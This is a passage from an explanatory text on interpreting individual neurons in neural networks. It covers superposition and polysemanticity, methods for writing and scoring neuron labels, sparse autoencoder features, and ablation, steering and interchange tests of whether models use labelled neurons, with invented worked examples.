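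To recover a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the concept's weight for that neuron, adds the two products and applies ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero. A text that states a temperature gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5. The sum for temperature is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The sums for chess notation and legal clauses are both about −0.5 and become zero, so the network correctly recovers only temperature.

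| Text contains (invented) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Recovered temperature | Recovered chess | Recovered legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess notation | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A legal clause | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A temperature and chess notation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B activates equally for temperatures and chess notation, so no single phrase describes it. The network makes no mistakes as long as each text contains only one of these concepts, but the two interfere with each other when they occur together.

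Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rare the concepts are. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%. A network that reserved one neuron for temperatures and the other for chess would fail on the 1% of texts that contain legal clauses. But if each concept occurred independently in half of all texts, two or more would occur together in 50% of texts, and sharing neurons would cause frequent errors.

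Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in the networks they trained. A network with two neurons and five concepts of differing importance stored only the two most important concepts when all five were always present to some degree. It stored four when each concept was absent 80% of the time, and all five at 90%. Without ReLU, a network never gains from storing more concepts than it has neurons, because it can't discard the negative sums. The researchers say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Unlike in a real hidden layer, no nonlinear function acts on their compressed list h.

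### Other possible causes

Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several others. A network might have fewer concepts than neurons but still spread each concept over several neurons. A suitable set of directions could then separate all the concepts perfectly, which is impossible when there are more concepts than neurons. The way networks learn may also play a part. In the post's experiments, small networks learned polysemantic neurons on tasks they could have solved with one concept per neuron, even when they had many more neurons than they needed.

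In the toy models of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the concepts that most improve the network's accuracy each get their own dimension, some of the least useful get none, and the rest share dimensions. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) adds that noise and regularisation during training can accidentally produce neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

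A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it responds to a concept that the researcher doesn't know. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little about thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction has two unrelated meanings.

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed an explanation called "recursive generalization" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In this account, a neuron first learns one pattern and then adds related ones as training continues. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training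 might think these responses were unrelated.

Cammarata also rejects an early example of superposition, in which the image network InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars in a group of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata helped find that example but now says no later neuron reads this combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after improvements to the network's architecture, with no change in its size or training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of arbitrary mixtures. This is good evidence that, at least in this network, having too few neurons did not make the original mixtures unavoidable. The essay presents its wider argument as a working hypothesis.

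The cause affects where someone writing labels should look for missing meanings. If superposition is responsible, knowing that a neuron responds to temperatures gives little idea of what else it responds to. If recursive generalization is responsible, the other meanings should be related, so a researcher can try similar spellings, synonyms and phrases that often occur nearby. In both cases, a complete label has to include all the meanings.

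### How a single label fails

Suppose another invented neuron is active on 200 of 100,000 passages. Half of these state a temperature, and the other half contain chess notation such as "Nf3". Twenty more passages of each kind don't activate it. As in the earlier example, the correlation treats every activation as 1 or 0.

| Label (invented case) | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
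|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated temperature | 120 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Chess notation | 120 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Letters or symbols next to digits | 6,000 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Stated temperature or chess notation | 240 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The labels "stated temperature" and "chess notation" each miss half of what the neuron responds to. An F1 of 0.63 is not low enough to show this, because "stated temperature" had an F1 of 0.60 even for the original temperature neuron, which responds mainly to temperatures. A single broader label, such as "letters or symbols next to digits", is worse because it fits thousands of passages that don't activate the neuron.

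A clearer sign of a polysemantic neuron is that two labels score equally well but fit different passages. Equal scores alone are not enough, because labels such as "stated temperatures" and "numbers with a degree sign" could also tie while fitting mostly the same passages. If the two labels have no passages in common, each must describe a separate part of the neuron's behaviour.

The label may also change with the range of activations. If chess notation produces activations of about 6 and temperatures about 3, an explainer given only the top examples will label the neuron "chess notation", while one given only weaker examples will label it "stated temperatures". The original temperature neuron also received different labels in different ranges, but "stated temperatures" fitted every range, and sentences about values in between also activated the neuron. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher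 can test inputs that share some properties with both chess notation and temperatures, such as "seat F3" and "20 km". If these don't activate the chess-and-temperature neuron, a shared pattern of letters and digits doesn't explain its responses.

Clustering the passages that activate a neuron can reveal the groups without any labels. But separate clusters do not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because passages about one concept can come from different contexts. Recipes and weather reports would probably form separate clusters for the original temperature neuron, even though one label fits both.

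### Writing several labels

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses clusters to write several labels for each neuron:

1. Run a large collection of web text through the model and take 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1% of the neuron's average activations.
2. Turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort these lists into five clusters.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 passages from each cluster with the highest average activations, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and ask for one label per cluster.
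4. Measure how similar the five labels are in meaning. A low average similarity suggests that the neuron is polysemantic.

OpenAI had described one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test the labels, the researchers adapted CoSy from images to text, computing the AUC by comparing texts generated from each label with control texts. They also tested labels that should have failed.

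| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC of the best of five | Average AUC of all five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from randomly grouped sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's labels clearly contain some information about the neurons. But the best of five labels taken from other neurons already reaches 0.65 by chance, which makes the 0.85 less impressive. The average of 0.65 suggests that many of PRISM's labels fit poorly. This is a particular problem because PRISM measures polysemanticity by how much a neuron's labels differ, so a neuron with one real meaning and four unrelated wrong labels would seem to have five meanings.

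The AUC also can't show whether the five labels together cover everything the neuron responds to, because this version hardly penalises labels that are too narrow. For the chess-and-temperature neuron, a better test would be to combine the labels with OR and measure the recall of the combined label.

Sampling from the top 1% may also be unsuitable for neurons that are rarely active. The chess-and-temperature neuron is active on 0.2% of passages, so it would be inactive on about 800 of PRISM's 1,000 passages, and the labels for some clusters might describe text that doesn't activate it.

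The Clustered Compositional Explanations method groups a neuron's activations into several ranges by strength, instead of dividing its examples by meaning, and searches for the best formula in each range. A neuron in an image network could therefore have one formula for its strongest responses and a different one for weaker ones. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) developed the method in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* because Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the highest activations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis, applies the method to the last layers of five image classifiers, with formulas of up to three concepts.

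Separate formulas cover more of a neuron's behaviour, but each may still fit poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin's later experiments with five ranges, for example, produced low IoUs.

If both methods worked perfectly, PRISM could separate passages about chess from passages about temperatures even if they produced equal activations, because they differ in meaning, whereas Clustered Compositional Explanations could separate them only if their activations differed. Clustered Compositional Explanations could also give different formulas to a neuron with one meaning, such as "oven" for high activations of the original temperature neuron and "winter weather" for low ones. Linear Explanations can also include several meanings, by using a weighted sum of concepts.

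### How common single-concept neurons are

Estimates of how many neurons have one clear meaning vary widely, largely because researchers count in different ways. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's labels accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons (1.7%). This is a strict test for polysemantic neurons, because if a neuron responds equally to two rare concepts, even a perfect label for one of them accounts for only half of the variation.

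Sparse probing works in the other direction, by starting with a concept and looking for neurons that predict it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of language models but allowed each one to use only k neurons:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b,

where a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and a high score means that the concept is present. If a classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron is a good predictor of the concept. If it needs more, the information is spread over several neurons. In the toy example, neuron B alone can't distinguish temperatures from chess notation, but a classifier that also uses neuron A can.

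The researchers found that early layers tended to spread many concepts over shared neurons, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to high-level concepts. But a good result with one neuron doesn't show that it responds to only one concept. If a researcher tests the chess-and-temperature neuron on weather reports and legal texts, it will seem to be a nearly perfect temperature neuron because neither source mentions chess.

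Another approach is to look for neurons that reappear when researchers retrain a model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts with very similar activations in the other models. These neurons usually had clear meanings, and the researchers sorted them into a few families.

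They also identified three roles that universal neurons play in the rest of the network. Some switch off attention heads, some make the model's prediction of the next token more or less certain, and others make a particular set of tokens more or less likely. An input label could leave out all of these roles. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appeared early in training, became more numerous and mostly remained universal, especially in later layers.

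The 1% to 5% figure is not an estimate of how many neurons are interpretable, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model without an exact counterpart in another. For example, one model might have a single neuron for all chess notation, while another has separate neurons for different pieces.

Estimates for newer models are much higher. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary results, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL, which required a short label to predict activations accurately. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on a judgment about what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For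 instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers traced which parts of the network caused a neuron's strong activations and which parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

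AI agents then ran experiments and wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This suggests the descriptions rarely missed a major part of what activated the neuron, because a label that covered only half of the chess-and-temperature neuron's behaviour would score about 75% on an equal mix of active and random passages. But a comparison with random text hardly penalises labels that are too broad. Even "number with a unit" would score 96% in the earlier scoring example.

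Predicting how strongly the neuron responds to each token is a harder test. The researchers disabled neurons, then replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

They also found that the model depends on relatively few activations at a time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how general this was by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token while keeping the rise in error to at most 2.9%.

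| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand how a model processed one token. The study also suggests that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only certain kinds of token has fewer chances to respond to others. It reports signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models but does not yet cover the one that Tigges and colleagues used. The same group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is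 still preliminary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promoted "John" in two questions that seem unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John. Some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs may therefore have a simple label based on their output.

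### Neurons or sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoder features because they expected these features to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. For the chess-and-temperature neuron, an autoencoder might find one feature for chess notation and another for stated temperatures. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave influential evidence for this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted features from a small one-layer language model and had a person rate how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

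One objection is that an autoencoder only approximates the original network. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's approximation usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later autoencoders may do better, but feature labels still leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

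Features can also be hard to label. Arora and colleagues point to two known problems. In splitting, a larger autoencoder divides one concept among several features. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one activates. For example, a feature for stated temperatures might not respond to oven temperatures because a separate feature does, so "stated temperatures" would be an inaccurate label. In the FADE tests, feature labels were also less useful than neuron labels for generating new texts that activated the unit.

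Arora and colleagues then tested whether features give a simpler account of what a model does than neurons do. In their experiment on verb forms, reading the numbers before an MLP's second matrix closed much of the gap between neurons and features. When they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for the model's choice of verb, which is close to the number of features needed. The result covers simple sentences, and the researchers say that circuits for more complex behaviour still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

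Neurons can also be useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top examples, automatic labels and effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

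The case for starting with features is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, especially for researchers who want to explain the network itself rather than an approximation of it. Features are still useful when a neuron's meanings are hard to separate. For example, a researcher who finds separate features for chess notation and temperatures can use them to suggest labels for the neuron, then test both labels on the neuron's own activations.

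## Finding out whether the network uses the neuron as the label suggests

A neuron can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose that the activations of two invented neurons, A and B, both follow the stated temperature perfectly, and that a later layer scores the word "coat" as

score = 10 − 2 × A + 0 × B.

"Stated temperature" is an equally good input label for neurons A and B, and recording their activations could never reveal the difference between them. But raising A's activation lowers the score for "coat", while raising B's has no effect. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses. This difference matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour, because editing neuron B would not change it.

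To test whether the network uses a neuron, a researcher can remove the neuron's signal, strengthen it, or replace it with the neuron's signal for another input, then look at the output.

### Ablation

Ablation fixes a neuron's activation at a constant value, so that it no longer depends on the input. For the invented temperature neuron, the steps could be:

1. Measure how often the model gives a sensible answer to prompts such as "It is −5 °C outside, so put on a".
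2. Run the same prompts with the activation fixed at zero or at its average over a dataset. The later layers work as usual, but with the changed value.
3. Measure the answers again.
4. Repeat the test on prompts unrelated to temperature, and with randomly chosen neurons.

If the model gets worse only on the temperature prompts, it relies on the neuron for those prompts. This doesn't show that the neuron encodes the temperature, because it might only indicate that the text contains a measurement. If the model doesn't get worse on any prompts, it may still use the neuron, because other neurons could carry the same information.

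The unrelated prompts matter because ablation can damage the model in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the damage was specific in six language models by removing the 0.1% of neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks. (In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.1% would be about 460 neurons.) Removing neurons selected on language tasks lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models could mostly still reason but made grammatical mistakes. When neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

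Researchers disagree about which constant to use. Arora and colleagues mainly use the average, because the neuron may rarely have a value of zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that the average did more damage than zero in their image networks, and chose zero. The choice may matter less when researchers remove many neurons at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared both methods on groups of neurons in language models and found that the drops in accuracy from the two methods had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98. The damage from using the average was somewhat more specific to the task.

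### Raising the activation

A researcher can steer the model by multiplying a neuron's activation or setting it to a high value, instead of removing its signal, and then see what the model produces. If raising the temperature neuron's activation makes the model write about heat, the neuron can promote that subject, but it may not do so at its normal activations. The highest activation recorded for this neuron was 6.3, and the later layers might react to a value of 30 in ways that never occur on ordinary text.

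Arora and colleagues stayed closer to the normal range when they tested the neuron that contributed most to naming a capital in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about the state containing Dallas. On most of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The neuron's automatic label was the word "is" in text about state capitals. The label describes where the neuron is active, but a reader would have to guess that the neuron helps the model name the capital.

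### Interchange intervention

An interchange intervention replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. Its main advantage is that we can use the label to predict which new answer the network should give, not just that its answer will get worse. The new activation is also one the neuron really produces, although it may not fit with the other neurons' activations.

To test whether the model uses the invented temperature neuron when it converts units, a researcher could use the prompt "The display shows 20 °C, which in Fahrenheit is":

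1. Check that the model answers correctly without any changes: 68 for 20 °C and 104 for 40 °C.
2. Run the 40 °C prompt, called the source, and save the neuron's activation at "°C", which is 4.9.
3. Run the 20 °C prompt, called the base, but replace the neuron's activation of 3.3 at "°C" with 4.9.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual and read its answer.

| Answer to the 20 °C prompt (invented) | What it suggests |
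|---|---|
| 104 | The model takes the temperature to convert from this neuron. |
| 86 (the answer for 30 °C) | The neuron affects the temperature, but other parts of the model do too. |
| 68 | Changing this neuron alone doesn't change the conversion. |
| "very warm" | The neuron affects the output, but not as a number to convert. |

One pair of prompts could give the expected answer by luck, so the researcher should test many pairs and calculate

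interchange accuracy = pairs in which the model gives the source's answer / all pairs.

A useful control is to take the new activation from a different sentence that also states 20 °C. The answer should then stay at 68. If it changes, the neuron is passing on something other than the temperature.

The result can depend heavily on the task. The researcher might also test prompts about clothing, always pairing a prompt about a cold day with one about a hot day.

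| Task (invented) | Pairs | Answers that match the source | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing between a coat and a T-shirt | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |

The model seems to use the neuron to choose clothes but not to convert units. This makes sense because the neuron's activation hardly changes between 60 °C and 100 °C, so it can't supply the exact number that a conversion needs. Someone who tested only the conversion might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the neuron.

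### How GPT-4's labels did

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions in the causal half of their audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They chose concepts that covered 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept. The table gives one of the two tasks for each concept.

| Concept | Share of labels | Start of the prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
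| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so … yesterday they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday … Today is | Thursday |
| Plural forms | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

GPT-2 XL could already do every task perfectly on the chosen words. For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of prompts and swapped the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons, from 1% to 100%. They selected the neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's labels for the concept had scored, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

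On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, so the labels would have been little help in deciding which neurons to edit. The exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen using labels had more effect than random ones but far less than neurons chosen by their activations.

Poor labels probably explain part of this result, since the same labels had also matched recorded activations poorly. Neurons that did follow a concept had an effect as a group. In the first layer, the 20% that followed it most closely accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Choosing neurons by their activations had an advantage in this comparison because it used the test prompts themselves, but the result shows that the tasks could detect an effect.

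The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as expected. In the middle and later layers, even swapping a whole layer had no effect unless they swapped several consecutive layers together. They concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding how a model uses a concept.

### Backup and activations outside the normal range

A single neuron may seem unimportant because others make up for its loss. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, removing one changes nothing, so researchers have to remove both to see that the model relies on them. Researchers have also seen parts of a network appear to compensate after an ablation, which they call self-repair.

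In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this backup is already active before the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons had a large effect on the answer, and other neurons counteracted it. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this counteraction also weakened, which could look as if the other neurons had started compensating.

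Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a second neuron that reacts to the first subtracts 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 3. This drop correctly measures how much the model depends on the neuron overall, but it understates the 4 that the neuron itself contributes.

To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main neurons in steps. Within the normal range of activations, the contributions of the others changed in nearly a straight line. If they switched on only after serious damage, their contributions should have stayed level and then jumped. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something.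 Seven of the ten attention heads they could test responded in a straight line, and all seven worked against the main signal. Both tasks have very short answers, so backup may work differently when a model writes longer text.

The steps also show how far an ordinary ablation can push a neuron outside its normal range. The researchers measure each change as a dose:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new activation) / (activation on the partner statement − original activation),

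where the midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner.

| New activation on the true statement (invented) | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | No change |
| 5 | 0 | No difference between true and false |
| 4 | −1 | Full swap with the false statement |
| 0 | −5 | Zero ablation |

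Zero ablation changes the activation by 6, three times as much as the swap, and takes it well below both natural values, so it does far more than remove the difference between true and false. Setting the activation to its average instead usually brings it closer to the midpoint of the two natural values, but the average can still be far from the midpoint when those values are close together.

The experiment also suggests that Huang and colleagues' test was strict. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, swapping one neuron removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, but on average the model still preferred the right answer. A test that counts only changed answers would mostly miss this neuron, even though it accounts for about half of the effect.

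### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case of a single neuron that seemed to matter is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and updates a set of hidden values as it goes. It learned only to predict the next byte of text, usually one character, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

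A simple threshold on one of the model's 4,096 units classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. The researchers then fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1, the reviews included one that began "Best hammock ever!" At −1, every sampled review contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

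The classification result shows only that the information is present. The effect of fixing the unit's value is evidence that the model also uses that information when generating text. However, the researchers held the unit at an extreme value throughout the text and judged the effect from samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the unit matters at its ordinary values.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the neuron was by training classifiers on the model's hidden values with and without it.

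| Values given to the classifier | IMDB accuracy | Stanford Sentiment Treebank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.77% | 91.87% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 91.46% | 88.52% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, 100 randomly chosen neurons usually gave better results than the sentiment neuron alone. The model held plenty of information about sentiment in other neurons.

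But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to use whatever information remained. OpenAI did not retrain the language model after changing the neuron, so the model could not adjust in this way. The deletions therefore show that the information is also available elsewhere, but not whether the model uses the neuron when it generates text.

Their other criticism is about what the label "sentiment" means. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Stanford test sentences, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final hidden values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Radford and colleagues had described their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, so "recent sentiment" may be a better label than "sentiment of the review".

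More recent work tends to find sentiment in groups of neurons or in directions in the activations. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of models, and that changing the activations along this direction affects the output. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set neurons in each layer to zero and measured how strongly the model's internal activations still pointed towards an emotion. Zeroing the first two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop, and zeroing up to 128 added little. This experiment measured the effect on the model's internal state, not on the emotion in its text.

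### Removing snow, trees and doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether units with clear labels mattered in image networks in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). One network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and measured how accurately the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The four units whose removal most reduced this accuracy had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

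| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

The network therefore relied almost entirely on the 20 most important units to recognise ski resorts. Removing them lowered its accuracy over all the scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The results were similar for the other kinds of scene. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removing them on different images, so these results are unlikely to come from choosing units that seemed important only by chance.

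The second network generated pictures of churches. Its units act before the picture exists, so their labels describe what appears in the output. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3%. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden, and the pictures still looked realistic.

The researchers also chose the 20 units that best matched doors and set them to high values at different positions in the picture. This easily added a door to a building, especially where there was a window, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. "Door" is therefore a reasonable label for these units, although their effect depends on the surrounding part of the picture.

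The two experiments support different conclusions about labels. In the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues chose units for their effects and then looked at the labels. This shows that important units can have sensible labels, but not how often a sensibly labelled unit is important. With the church pictures, they chose units by their labels and then measured the effects, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. The church units had the effects their labels suggested, but the experiments changed 20 units at once, so they don't show that changing any one of them would have been enough.

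### Selective neurons and important neurons

It seems natural that a neuron that responds strongly to one class of image should be important. Morcos and colleagues tested this in several image classifiers. They measured how selective each unit was with

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes).

If a unit's average activation is 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit active on only one class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error.

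In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between units' selectivity and their importance was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. In a larger network, ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

This result is compatible with the ski resort result because the two studies measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured the error over all classes. A unit that matters only for ski resorts would have little effect on that total, even if the network couldn't recognise a ski resort without it. A fair test of the label "snow" should therefore measure accuracy on scenes with snow, not only overall accuracy.

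Another possible reason is that when one selective unit is removed, others make up for it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a follow-up study in which removing units one at a time gave the same result, but removing many together gave signs that selectivity was useful. To avoid this problem, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty for selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn selective units, and sometimes do better without them. But a network that has already learned selective units may still depend on them.

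### Labels drawn from the output

If a label should describe how a unit affects the output, it makes sense to base the label on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways of doing this.

The first, vocabulary projection, uses only the model's weights. An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the token's list of numbers, and the model turns this list into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Applying the same calculation to the direction alone gives

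word scores = output matrix × normalised direction.

Suppose the temperature neuron's direction is (2, −1). Leaving out the normalisation, the scores for three words might be:

| Word | Row of the output matrix (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, −0.5) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5 |
| of | (0.1, 0.2) | 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0 |
| coat | (−0.5, 1) | 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 1 = −2 |

The neuron makes "hot" more likely and "coat" less likely. A language model then writes a label from the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This method takes very little compute, but it describes only the neuron's direct effect on the output. The labels were less accurate for neurons in early layers, probably because many later layers can still change the neuron's effect.

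The other method, token change, includes those later layers. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages, run it again with the unit set to a high value, and calculate the average change in each word's score. A language model then writes a label from the words whose scores changed most. This method doesn't require searching for top examples, but like any steering experiment, it may push the unit outside its normal range.

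For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, combining these output labels with input labels improved results by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method, on tests of both what activates a unit and what it does to the output. Of the two ways to combine them, giving the labelling model all the raw information at once generally worked better for predicting what activates a unit, while joining the finished labels worked better for predicting its effects. The main exception was the set of labels that Transluce had selected for Llama's neurons by simulation score, which remained the best at predicting what activated those neurons.

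The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature had an input label about political events and an output label about days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection.

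Output labels can also help find text that activates a feature. Some features seem dead because nothing in the probing dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the words that such features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the seemingly dead features in the running total that passes from layer to layer, but only 9.1% of those in MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts contained just one of these words after the start-of-text marker.

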